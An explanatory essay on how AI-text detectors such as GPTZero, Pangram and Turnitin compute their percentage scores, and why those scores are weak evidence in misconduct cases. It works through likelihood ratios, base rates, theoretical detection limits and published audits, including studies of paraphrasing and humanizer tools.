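# AI-Detection Percentages as Evidence of Authorship When the Scores Can Be Shifted

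## What the percentage on an AI-detection report means

An AI-text detector is software that estimates, from the finished text alone, whether a language model wrote it. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Universities and schools use detectors on student work, and some publishers use them too. The reader usually sees the result as one percentage for the whole document, called the document score, which can lead to a misconduct case.

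If a ten-page essay comes back marked "30% AI-generated", one reader will conclude that a language model wrote three of the ten pages. Another will conclude that there is a 30% chance that a model wrote the essay, which makes the student more likely innocent than not. The figure could also be a raw model score, rescaled to 0–100, that means only "higher is more machine-like". In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) adds two more possibilities, a percentile within some reference collection and a measure of similarity, and observes that the percent sign does not show which kind of figure a report contains. The percentages from GPTZero, Pangram and Turnitin, three widely used commercial detectors, have different meanings.

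### What a detector measures

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so running one on a finished essay gives a probability for each word the writer chose. The usual summary is perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Machine text tends to have lower perplexity because language models favour probable words. Zheng (2026), in *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?*, measured Chinese texts with a small language model and got a perplexity of about 10.7 for the AI-written ones and 16.5 for the human ones.

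Low perplexity is a real statistical signal, but it has more than one cause, because people also write predictable prose. Schnell cites people writing in a second language with a narrower vocabulary, and technical fields that encourage standard phrasing.

Other detectors, including GPTZero, learn from labelled examples. Engineers collect texts marked "human" or "AI" and adjust a neural network until its outputs match the labels. GPTZero's training database holds about 16 million news documents, 8 million web articles and 234,000 essays, according to *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026). A network trained this way learns whatever distinguishes the two groups, including accidental differences. In the samples *GPTZero* reproduces from one collection of scientific papers, the human text is all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI text has normal typography.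 A network could classify such texts well from spacing alone, so the GPTZero team cleans its data before training.

Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already had when it added AI detection, also uses a trained network. In its FAQ, Turnitin says that nobody programmed the model to evaluate perplexity or any other named signal, and that individual results may therefore not be explainable feature by feature. The learned patterns can still track predictability, and Turnitin says in the same FAQ that the classifiers are trained to detect differences in word probability. Either approach bases the score only on the text itself, not on drafts, keystrokes or chat logs.

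### From windows to a document score

Detectors usually split a long essay into short stretches of text, called windows, score each one separately, and then combine the scores. According to Zheng, deployed detectors typically use windows of at most 512 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. GPTZero splits only documents that are too long for its model, and its windows do not overlap. Adam and colleagues mention the average, median and maximum as possible ways to combine the window scores, but do not disclose which one GPTZero uses.

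How a detector divides a document into segments can affect the result. In May 2026, Pangram released version 3.3.1, which kept the underlying model and changed only the algorithm for segmenting longer documents. Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 3.3*, warned that the change would affect documents of more than 450 words, a length that most university essays exceed.

A common way to combine windows, and the one Zheng uses, is an average weighted by length. If window *i* contains *Lᵢ* words (or tokens) and has a score *sᵢ* between 0 and 1, the document score *S* is

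S = (L₁s₁ + L₂s₂ + … + Lₙsₙ) ÷ (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ)

Now imagine two essays of 3,000 words, each cut into ten windows of 300 words. In the patchwork essay, three windows score 98% and seven score 1%. The average is (3 × 98 + 7 × 1) ÷ 10 = 30.1, which the report rounds to 30%. In the even essay all ten windows score 30%, and the average is again 30%. Other ways of combining the same windows pull the two essays apart:

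| Way of combining the ten windows | Patchwork essay | Even essay |
|---|---|---|
| Length-weighted average | 30% | 30% |
| Median window | 1% | 30% |
| Highest window | 98% | 30% |
| Share of windows scoring 50% or more | 30% | 0% |

The average also depends on the length of each window. If the three high-scoring windows in the patchwork essay were 150 words each instead of 300, the essay's average would drop to 18%, even though those passages would look just as machine-like.

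If we generously treat each window score as the true probability that a language model wrote that window, the length-weighted average is the expected share of the essay that a model wrote. This is informative for the patchwork essay, where almost certainly three windows came from a model and seven did not. It is much less informative for the even essay, because the average is 30% whether one author, human or machine, wrote the whole essay or the source of each window was independent of the others. In the first case, there is a 70% chance that none of the essay came from a model. In the second, that chance is 0.7^10, or about 3%.

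An essay that scores 30% in each of its ten windows could also have been written by a person and then lightly edited by a model throughout. Since version 3.0, Pangram has scored the "strength" of AI involvement to handle such texts. On a scale of that kind, 30% could reflect the extent of the editing rather than doubt about the source.

### What GPTZero, Pangram and Turnitin report

GPTZero's percentage is closest to a probability. In *What AI Range Is Acceptable?*, a guide on the company's site, Barlow reads a 10% score as roughly a one in ten chance that AI wrote the document, and calls it "a huge misconception" that such percentages always measure how much of the text AI wrote. Adam and colleagues, engineers at the company, point out that a 50% score from a detector with only two categories can mean either that half of the text is certainly AI-written or that the whole text has an even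 chance of being AI-written. GPTZero therefore gives separate probabilities that a document is human, AI or mixed.

GPTZero might give an essay a 60% probability of being human, 10% mixed and 30% AI. By default, it labels the document with the most probable category. At least one of three percentages that add up to 100 must be above 33, so an essay with a 30% AI probability is always labeled human or mixed under that rule. The AI category also includes texts that a person wrote and a language model then polished, so a student who drafted every paragraph could still get a high AI probability.

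GPTZero also adjusts the network's raw output before displaying the probabilities. It changes low-confidence "AI" and "mixed" predictions to "human", but still displays low figures. The company made this adjustment because it believes that most users will not set their own cut-off and that a false accusation does harm.

Pangram's headline percentage is the share of a text that shows patterns typical of a language model. *What does your AI detection score mean?* (Pangram, 2026) gives the example of a ten-page paper with a 30% score, in which roughly three pages show these patterns. Pangram's software for programmers, documented in *Python package*, reports separate fractions for AI-written, AI-assisted and human-written text. In one sample result from Pangram, these are 70%, 20% and 10%. The guide counts "AI-generated or AI-assisted writing" together, which gives 90%, but a programmer who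 reads only the AI-written fraction will report 70%. The gap could be wider for the even essay, because a detector built like this could label all ten of its windows "lightly AI-assisted" and return an AI-written fraction of zero.

Besides the headline share, a report can include scores for individual parts of the text. In the model card for version 3.1, Pangram (2026) lists a label and an assistance score between 0 and 1 for each window. Pangram 4 followed in July 2026. eesel AI's *Pangram 4*, a guide to its output, explains that a segment score of 0.62 is a blended estimate of AI involvement and that the label beside it is calculated separately. It also quotes Pangram's warning that the accompanying confidence rating "is not a calibrated probability estimate", so "High confidence" does not mean the result is right 95% of the time. Version 3.1 gave no result for texts under 75 words, while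 Pangram's guide discusses scores of 10% and 15% like any others.

Turnitin also reports a share, in its case of sentences, and it changed the calculation in October 2026. Turnitin's *What is AI writing detection?* describes the earlier method, which split a paper into overlapping segments of a few hundred words and based the document figure on their average scores. According to Turnitin, the model now gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1 that takes the surrounding text into account, labels every sentence above a fixed cut-off as AI, and reports the percentage of sentences labeled.

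Counting the sentences that score above a cut-off can give a very different result from averaging their scores. Turnitin does not state its cut-off, so 0.50 is used here only as an illustration. If every sentence in an essay scores 0.30, the document score is 0%. If every sentence scores 0.51, the document score is 100%, while an average would have risen only from 30% to 51%. Counting distinguishes an essay that mixes high-scoring and low-scoring sentences from one whose sentences all score about the same, but it does not show how close each sentence came to the cut-off.

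A score of 30% on a Turnitin report means that the software flagged 30% of the text it counted, which may be less than the whole submission. It excludes headings, lists, references, tables and code, and requires at least 300 words of continuous prose. The score also tends to underestimate the AI share, because Turnitin accepts missing some machine text to avoid accusing human writers. The company gives the example of a paper with a score of 50% that might contain as much as 65% AI writing.

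Unlike GPTZero and Pangram, Turnitin doesn't show a number for results from 1% to 19%. It prints an asterisk instead and highlights nothing, because it considers false alarms a risk at that level. A score of 30% is therefore near the bottom of what a Turnitin user can see, while GPTZero and Pangram routinely display much lower scores.

### From score to flag

A percentage becomes a verdict when somebody compares it with a threshold and flags the text if it scores at or above that threshold. Two rates describe how a threshold performs: the false-positive rate, which is the share of human-written texts flagged, and the true-positive rate, which is the share of AI-written texts flagged. Some sources instead report the false-negative rate, the share of AI-written texts missed, which equals 100% minus the true-positive rate. For example, *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues,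 2026) gives a false-negative rate of 0.34%, which is equivalent to a true-positive rate of 99.66%.

The false-positive and true-positive rates both depend on the threshold. In an invented example, a university tests a detector on 1,000 essays that it knows students wrote unaided and 1,000 that it generated with AI. With the threshold at 20%, the detector might flag 30 of the human essays and 950 of the generated ones, a false-positive rate of 3% and a true-positive rate of 95%. With the threshold at 60%, the same scores might result in flags on 5 human essays and 800 generated ones, lowering the rates to 0.5% and 80%. Raising the threshold can never increase either rate, so reducing false accusations generally means missing more AI text.

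The error rates also depend on which verdicts count as a flag. When Epoch AI, a research group, compared three detectors on passages written entirely by humans or entirely by AI, it counted only an "AI" verdict as a detection, so a "Mixed" verdict on an AI-written passage counted as a miss. An instructor who also treats "Mixed" as grounds for an accusation will get different error rates from the same detector.

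Turnitin uses a hidden threshold to classify sentences and a public threshold of 20% to decide whether the instructor sees a number. The company's aim of keeping false positives under 1% applies to documents that score above 20%. The instructor or the university then sets a threshold for acting on the number, and teachers disagree widely about what it should be. An error rate measured at one of these thresholds does not apply to the others.

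Whether a 30% score should count against a student depends on whether it is proof of AI authorship, evidence of it, or neither. Proof would be a result that human writing could not produce, and Schnell calls the assumption that no human could have written a piece of ordinary prose "an audacious claim". Evidence is a result that turns up more often when a language model wrote the text than when a person did. If 30% turned up equally often in both cases, it would be neither. In *How should I review the AI Writing report?*, Turnitin asks instructors to treat its score as "a single data point", which presents the score as evidence but not proof. Even that claim needs support, particularly since Zheng has shown that software can rewrite a document until its score is close to a chosen number. Supporting it requires knowing how often human-written and AI-written texts each receive a score like the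 one on the report, and the percentage itself contains neither frequency.

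## When a score counts as evidence: the probability theory

The likelihood ratio is a standard measure of how strongly a result supports one explanation over another. For a detection score, it is the score's frequency among AI-written texts divided by its frequency among human-written texts. A ratio above 1 supports AI authorship, a ratio below 1 supports human authorship, and a ratio of exactly 1 is uninformative. Hicks, Buckleton and colleagues (2022) explain this last point to scientists who report DNA results in court in *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation*.

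The invented university test of 1,000 human essays and 1,000 generated ones can supply the numbers. Its counts at the 20% and 60% thresholds divide the essays into three bands:

| Document score | Human essays | AI essays | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 5 | 800 | 160 |
| From 20% to just under 60% | 25 | 150 | 6 |
| Under 20% | 970 | 50 | about 0.05 |

A score of 30% is evidence of AI authorship here because its band holds six times as many AI essays as human ones. An instructor who knew only that the essay had passed the 20% threshold would instead divide 950 by 30 and get a ratio of about 32. That ratio is too high for this essay because it includes scores above 60%, which are much stronger evidence of AI authorship.

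A score in the middle band is evidence of AI authorship only if AI essays fall there more often than human essays do, so it is not enough to know that just 2.5% of the human essays do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of a child abuse case in which a prosecutor points out that only 3% of non-abused children rock back and forth. If 3% of abused children also rock, the rocking is not evidence of abuse.

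### Why the base rate matters

The likelihood ratio measures how far a result should shift an opinion, so the final probability also depends on the starting point. Bayes' rule connects the two:

odds after the score = likelihood ratio × odds before the score

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 1% probability is odds of 1 to 99. Before anyone looks at the score, the natural starting point is the base rate, which is the share of AI-written texts among the texts the university is checking.

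Schnell considers a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human-written ones (95% sensitivity and 95% specificity). If 1% of essays are AI-written, then 10,000 essays include 100 AI-written ones, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 human essays, so only 95 of the 590 flagged essays, or about 16%, are AI-written. If half of the essays are AI-written, the same detector correctly flags 4,750 and wrongly flags 250, so a flagged essay has a 95% chance of being AI-written.

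The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 5 = 19 in both cases, and only the base rate differs. The next table applies Bayes' rule to Schnell's flag and to the two higher bands of the invented test.

| Base rate | Score of 20–60% (ratio 6) | Schnell's flag (ratio 19) | Score of 60% or more (ratio 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 16% | 62% |
| 10% | 40% | 68% | 95% |
| 50% | 86% | 95% | 99% |

The probability that a human essay gets flagged is different from the probability that a flagged essay was written by a human. Someone who concludes that a flagged essay must be 95% likely to be AI-written because the detector flags only 5% of human essays has confused the two, a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a defense attorney's fallacy, which is to dismiss evidence as worthless because the final probability is still low. A flag that raises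 the probability of AI authorship from 1% to 16% is a good reason to look further, but not to punish anyone.

Real base rates can be far from 1%. Isley, Gaebler and Goel ran GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications to one American master's programme in public policy for *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026). In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classified with high confidence as AI-written, compared with virtually none in the three cycles before ChatGPT. The base rate for a single essay is lower, because each applicant wrote five, but Schnell's 16% would still be far too low an estimate of the probability that a flagged essay in that pool was AI-written.

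The same data raise a fairness problem. The share was 69.3% among international applicants and 38.6% among domestic ones. A committee that used separate base rates for the two groups might be more accurate on average, but it would be counting nationality against international applicants by assigning them a higher probability of AI use than domestic applicants with the same score.

### What a displayed 98% leaves out

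Even if a displayed "98%" is a genuine probability, it depends on the base rate, or share of AI-written texts, in the collection used to calibrate the detector. Suppose a company calibrated its detector on equal numbers of human and AI texts, and 98% of the texts scoring 98% were AI-written. The odds that a text with that score is AI-written are 49 to 1, and since the starting odds were even, the likelihood ratio is also 49. In a class where 10% of essays are AI-written, an essay with the same score has about an 84% probability of being AI-written. At a base rate of 1%, the probability is about 33%.

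A 30% score can be evidence for either human or AI authorship, depending on what share of the company's collection was AI-written. In the balanced collection, the score's odds are 3 to 7, a likelihood ratio of about 0.43, which makes it evidence of human authorship. An instructor who started from a 10% base rate should lower the probability of AI authorship to about 5%. But if only 10% of the texts in the collection were AI-written, a calibrated 30% would correspond to a likelihood ratio of almost 4 and would count against the student.

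Hicks and colleagues recommend that the scientist report the likelihood ratio and the court judge the odds before and after considering that evidence. The same division would suit universities, because a detector company can measure how often its scores occur in each kind of text but does not know what share of a particular class used AI or what else the instructor knows about the student.

### The limit on any detector

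Better engineering can raise likelihood ratios only up to a point, because some texts could have come from either source. To see where the limit lies, suppose that people and models each write half of all texts, and that an ideal detector knows exactly how probable every text is from each source. Suppose also that only four texts are possible:

| Text | Probability if human | Probability if AI | Likelihood ratio | Smaller probability |
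|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 50% | 10% | 0.2 | 10% |
| X | 30% | 20% | 0.67 | 20% |
| Y | 15% | 30% | 2 | 15% |
| Z | 5% | 40% | 8 | 5% |

The detector's average error is lowest when it always chooses the more likely source, which is human for W and X and AI for Y and Z. It then wrongly flags 20% of human texts (15% + 5%) and misses 30% of AI texts (10% + 20%), for an average error of 25%. Choosing the less likely source for any of the four would raise that average.

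The last column adds up to 50%, which is the overlap between the two distributions, and the average error is half of it. Total variation distance, written TV, is one minus the overlap. In general, if *H(x)* and *A(x)* are the probabilities of text *x* from a human and from an AI, the ideal detector's average error is ½ Σ min(*H(x)*, *A(x)*), where Σ means adding up over all possible texts. The smaller of two numbers equals half of their sum minus half of the difference between them, and *H* and *A* each add up to 1. Therefore

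Σ min(H(x), A(x)) = 1 − ½ Σ |H(x) − A(x)| = 1 − TV

smallest average error = ½ (1 − TV)

When TV is 0, the two distributions are identical and the detector does no better than chance. The error is zero only when TV is 1, meaning no text could come from both sources. In the toy case, TV is 0.5, and none of the four texts proves AI authorship because people sometimes write each of them.

TV also limits how far the true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate. In the toy case the gap is 70% minus 20%, or 50 points, which is the maximum for this TV. A detector that flagged only Z would wrongly flag fewer human texts (5%) but would also catch fewer AI texts (40%). Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, calculate that catching 90% of AI text with a false-positive rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89.

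The formula assumes that AI-written and human-written texts are equally common. If only 1% of texts were AI-written, even text Z would have a 7% chance of coming from a model. The detector would then make the fewest errors by never flagging anything, so a low overall error rate doesn't show that a detector is useful.

### Rewriting narrows the gap, more text widens it

Nobody knows the TV for real essays, because nobody can list the probability of every possible text. Sadasivan and colleagues expect it to shrink as models get better at imitating people, and they found that rewriting AI text with paraphrasing software made it harder to detect. They also estimated the distance between human text and the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and found that it fell as the models grew. To make the estimate feasible, they grouped the whole vocabulary into five sets of tokens, so the result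 is weak evidence about current models. The more recent admissions data count against complete convergence, because GPTZero could hardly have gone from flagging almost nobody to flagging more than half of the applicants if AI essays had become indistinguishable from human ones.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that detection becomes easier when the detector sees more text from the same source. If the samples are independent, the TV between the AI and human collections rises towards 1 as the number of samples grows, however small the distance for one sample, δ. The number needed grows roughly as 1/δ², so halving δ quadruples the text required. In one of the paper's experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages instead of one raised its AUROC, the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one, from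 73% to 97%.

The two results may look contradictory, but the four-text example can accommodate both. Suppose that rewriting moves each AI probability halfway towards the human one, which cuts TV from 0.5 to 0.25. Suppose also that the detector sometimes gets two independent texts from the same source. Its smallest average errors are:

| | One text | Two texts |
|---|---|---|
| Original AI text | 25% | 18% |
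| Rewritten AI text | 37.5% | 32.4% |

Rewriting raises the error with either one text or two, and adding a second text lowers it whether or not the texts were rewritten. Chakraborty and colleagues saw the same pattern with real detectors. Paraphrasing reduced detection performance by about 15%, but longer passages still improved it.

Chakraborty and colleagues' motivating example is a social media account with many posts, whereas an instructor often has one essay. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, treats the essay as a single sample and concludes that the theorem offers no useful guarantee when the distance is small. That is too pessimistic if the sentences count as separate samples, which is how Chakraborty and colleagues apply the theorem. But sentences in one essay share an author, topic and style, and the version of the theorem for dependent samples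 requires more text. A long essay is therefore better evidence than a short one, but not in proportion to its number of sentences. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) adds that AI texts contain stretches that closely resemble human writing, and that reliable detection gets harder as the proportion of such stretches rises.

Instructors who run an essay through a second detector face the same problem. Two flags with a likelihood ratio of 19 each would multiply to 361 if the detectors' errors were independent. If both detectors react to the same plain vocabulary, the second flag adds very little. A paediatrician made this mistake at the British trial of Sally Clark, whose two infant sons had died, by squaring a 1 in 8,543 chance of sudden infant death to get 1 in 73 million. The calculation ignored any genetic or environmental cause the two deaths might have shared.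 The court convicted Clark of murder, and an appeal later reversed the verdict.

### No single distribution of human writing

The calculations so far use a single set of probabilities for human text, which assumes that everyone writes alike. Schnell objects that a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist revising a paragraph for the fifteenth time and a scientist writing in a second language are not one stable source of text. AI text also varies with the model, its version, the prompt and any later editing. A detector that separates one group of writers from one model very well may do much worse with a different group or model.

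Garland shows how this variety affects false accusations. Suppose a student's writing is within a total variation distance of 0.05 of AI output. A detector that catches 80% of AI texts must flag at least 75% of that student's own essays, because the two rates cannot differ by more than 5 points. If 10% of students write this way, the detector flags at least 7.5% of all honest essays, even if it never flags anyone else. This limit applies to any detector that is given only one finished text and catches at least 80% of AI texts.

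Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured how many students write that much like a model. Isley and colleagues found virtually no flags on admissions essays from before ChatGPT, and no sign that international applicants had a higher false-positive rate. If GPTZero catches most AI-written admissions essays, these results imply that very few of those applicants wrote like a model. More students may do so on other assignments. Garland expects a 500-word summary of a set article to leave less room for individual style than a personal reflection.

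A detector with a low average false-positive rate can still wrongly flag some students far more often than others. For example, a detector might catch 95% of AI texts and wrongly flag 1% of human essays overall, with a rate of 0.5% for most students and 10.5% for one student in twenty. A flag would then have a likelihood ratio of 190 for most students and only about 9 for the rest. If 10% of the essays in each group are AI-written, a flagged essay has a 95% chance of being AI-written in the larger group and a 50% chance in the smaller one. The instructor usually cannot tell which group a student belongs to without samples of that student's earlier writing.

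Garland shows that if a university requires a false-positive rate below 1% for every individual student, and even one student writes within 0.05 of AI output, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI texts.

### From resemblance to a breach of the rules

Even an exact likelihood ratio and base rate would give only the probability that a model produced a text, while a misconduct finding is about whether a particular student broke a rule. Schnell describes a chain of four inferences: the text resembles machine writing, a model produced it, this student used the model, and the student broke the rules. Forensic scientists make similar distinctions. A DNA match may indicate whose blood was at the scene without establishing how it got there or whether anyone committed a crime.

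The score is most directly evidence of how closely the text resembles AI-generated writing. Even to use it this way, the university needs to know what the percentage means and whether anyone has tested the detector on similar assignments by similar writers.

To infer a text's source from its resemblance to AI writing, a university needs the likelihood ratio, the base rate and a definition of "AI-written" that matches its question. Schnell's own essay shows how hard the definition can be. Schnell chose the problem and asked GPT-5.6 Pro about it. The model suggested structures and generated parts of the early drafts. Schnell then corrected errors, rewrote most sections and used another model to edit some of the language. A detector's "AI" label could be correct by its maker's definition and still not show whether Schnell worked out the argument.

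Evidence that a model was involved does not establish that the accused student was responsible. A partner in a group project may have pasted in the passage, or a paid editor may have run the essay through a chatbot. Drafts, notes and version histories can help settle this, as can a conversation with the student. Schnell compares such a conversation to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator asks questions to tell a person from a machine. The limit of ½(1 − TV) applies to whatever the examiner observes, and an instructor who can base each question on the last answer may observe something far more revealing than the finished essay. But oral answers also depend on nerves and fluency, and a student who understands the argument may still have had a model write it up.

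The last inference, from AI use to a breach of the rules, depends on what the rules allowed. In the master's programme, applicants had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI, so proving that an applicant used it would nearly prove a breach. In a course that permits AI grammar correction, a student could use a model to correct every paragraph without breaking the rules.

Each step from a flagged passage to a finding of misconduct adds uncertainty. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a model wrote the passage, a 90% chance that the student was responsible if it did, and an 80% chance that this kind of use was against the rules. The probability that the student broke the rules in this way is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 68%.

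## Error rates on texts whose origin is known

The likelihood ratios so far came from invented counts. To get real counts, researchers run a detector on texts whose origin they know and count its mistakes. They usually take human texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and generate the AI texts themselves. The best commercial detectors now make very few errors on unedited human text and on AI text generated from plain prompts. They do much worse when a person and a model have both shaped the wording, or when someone has tried to disguise AI text.

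### The University of Chicago audit

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and a free one, RoBERTa, which OpenAI had trained to recognise GPT-2 output. The human texts were 1,992 passages from public collections, all written before 2020. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage, similar in content and length.

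Jabarian and Imas first gave each detector the threshold that best separated human from AI passages in each genre. The commercial detectors then had these false-positive rates:

| Human passages | Number | Average words | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts | 1,000 | 967 | 0% | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Résumés | 192 | 790 | 0% | 0% | 0.13% |
| News articles | 300 | 460 | 0.08% | 1.00% | 0.26% |
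| Blog posts | 200 | 199 | 0% | 0.50% | 0% |
| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 133 | 0.75% | 1.00% | 2.18% |
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 80 | 0.50% | 2.38% | 1.70% |

RoBERTa wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of the human passages, depending on the genre, so the commercial products' good results do not extend to every detector an instructor might find online.

No detector beat Pangram in any genre, but Pangram still wrongly flagged some news articles and reviews, and it missed 2% of the restaurant reviews by Gemini. It erred more often on passages under 50 words, wrongly flagging 2.5% of the human restaurant reviews and missing 22% of the news passages by Claude Opus 4. The 22% is probably two passages out of nine, because every miss rate for short news passages is a multiple of one ninth.

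These thresholds make the detectors look more accurate than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose them using the same passages on which they then counted the errors, whereas a university has to set its threshold in advance. With the threshold at 50% for every detector and genre, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. Depending on which model wrote the AI passages, Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of them, GPTZero between 0.3% and 2.9%, and Originality.ai between 2.7% and 37%.

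GPTZero's false-positive rate was 0.7% at every threshold tested from 10% to 90%. The same 14 or so human passages must therefore have scored 90% or more, so raising the threshold within that range would not have cleared any of them.

Pangram falsely flagged none of the 1,992 passages, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.15%. This limit comes from a general rule that if a detector makes no mistakes on *n* independent texts, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.15%, a university that checks 20,000 human-written essays would get 30 false flags. Even then, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of about 650, since Pangram flagged at least 97% of the AI passages.

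That ratio applies to texts like the ones in the audit, which included no student essays. The human passages came from well-known public collections, which detector companies may also have used for training. Some of the AI passages were easy to identify, such as one in the appendix in which Claude Sonnet 4 declines to write jokes about people with dwarfism and offers other wordplay instead. The National Bureau of Economic Research published a later version in September 2025, in which Jabarian and Imas again conclude that only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without missing much more AI text.

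### Newer models and imitated styles

Epoch AI ran a similar test with the detector versions available in June 2026 and three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its human texts were 495 passages from before 2022, each about 500 words long, by 99 published authors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction.

The models first wrote 297 passages from simple prompts, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. Pangram missed none of them, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 texts from recent models. Plain AI text therefore remains detectable, although some theorists expected better language models to make it undetectable.

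Epoch AI also showed each model five passages by one author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest genre, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations by Gemini. Some of the misses were "Mixed" verdicts, and counting those as detections would lower the overall miss rates to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero. Any student with a few old essays could write the same kind of prompt, so the near-perfect detection rates for simple prompts probably overstate how often detectors catch students who make a small effort to avoid detection.

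### When the same flag is right and wrong

People often write a draft and have a model improve the wording, a case that purely human and purely AI texts leave out. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They collected 642 abstracts of research papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–2015 and 336 from 2023–2025. Gemini 3 Flash then rewrote each abstract twice, once from the abstract alone and once with the full article as context, and wrote a third version from the article alone.

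With a threshold of 50%, Pangram and GPTZero flagged these shares:

| Text | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Rewritten from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Rewritten with the article for context | 80.1% | 45.4% | 82.1% | 51.2% |
| New abstract from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.1% |

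The zeros for the older originals agree with the Chicago audit. The flags on recent originals are harder to interpret because nobody knows which of those authors used AI, and Karr and colleagues do not count these flags as confirmed errors. Pangram's rate ran from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. The paper links high scores to long words and academic vocabulary, yet neither detector flagged any of the 152 political science and theology abstracts from 2013–2015. Unless scholarly prose in those fields has changed a great deal since then, AI use is a likelier explanation for most of the recent flags than detectors mistaking a theologian's normal prose for AI.

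Pangram flagged 197 of the 306 older abstracts that Gemini had rewritten from the abstract alone (second row of the table). If a model's rewrite counts as AI writing, Pangram made 197 correct detections and missed 109. If the model is treated as a copy editor and the text still belongs to the human author, the 197 flags are false accusations. Karr and colleagues describe both readings and say the choice depends on the institution's rules. A university that bans all generative AI would adopt the first, while one that allows help with clarity but forbids ghostwriting would fall somewhere between the two.

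How much weight a flag carries depends heavily on whether the rules allow AI rewriting. Under a total ban, the only permitted texts are the untouched originals, and Pangram flagged none of the 306 older ones. Even if its true false-positive rate were 1%, a flag would still be almost 100 times as likely for a newly generated abstract as for a human one. If the rules allow rewriting and half of the honest authors use it, Pangram would flag about 32% of permitted texts (197 of 612), and the likelihood ratio would drop to about 3.

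Karr and colleagues call these rewrites light edits, which may understate them. Gemini's instructions were to make the abstract sound better and more human-like and to change at least something, and they did not limit it to grammar. A student who only accepts spelling corrections could face a much lower risk of being flagged. Pangram was still detecting real traces of the model in the wording. Among the older abstracts, a rewritten version had a 98% chance of getting a higher Pangram score than an original.

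Karr and colleagues then ran every text through Undetectable AI, one of several "humanizers" sold to disguise AI writing. Pangram and GPTZero each missed at least 96% of the disguised AI versions. After another humanizer, StealthGPT, rewrote the passages in the Chicago audit, Pangram missed at most 5% in every genre, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. The two studies used different detector versions and texts as well as different humanizers, so Pangram's success against StealthGPT is not a reason to trust it against other humanizers.

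Karr and colleagues conclude from these results that honest editing is more likely to be punished than disguised cheating. They compare an honest author who does not try to hide the editing with a cheat who pays to disguise the text. The team did not check that the humanized abstracts kept their scientific meaning, so it is unclear whether the disguised text would be usable.

### Agreement between detectors

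Checking an essay with a second detector helps least when the text is hard to classify. Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Across all the original and rewritten abstracts, Pangram and GPTZero had a kappa of 0.50 for the older papers and 0.54 for the recent ones. For humanized abstracts, kappa fell to about 0.2.

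*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports a higher kappa, 0.76, for the same two products on 1,000 news articles. That sample excluded every article that Pangram had labeled mixed, possibly AI or likely AI, which removed many of the difficult cases. GPTZero still classified 108 of Pangram's 500 "AI" articles as human, while the opposite disagreement occurred for only 10 articles. Because the articles' origin was unknown, the comparison cannot show which detector was right.

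A general-purpose language model is no substitute for a second detector. When Karr and colleagues used GPT-5 Nano to judge the abstracts from 2013–2015, it flagged 47% of the originals as AI-written.

### More polishing, similar flag rates

If a detector measured how much a model contributed, heavier editing should produce more flags. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (Saha and Feizi, 2025) tested this with 300 human-written texts, including blog posts, emails, speeches and paper abstracts. Five language models polished the texts to four degrees, from "extremely minor" to "major". In a second series, the instructions specified what share of the words to change, from 1% to 75%. Saha and Feizi discarded versions that strayed too far from the original meaning, which left about 14,700 polished texts for twelve detectors to score.

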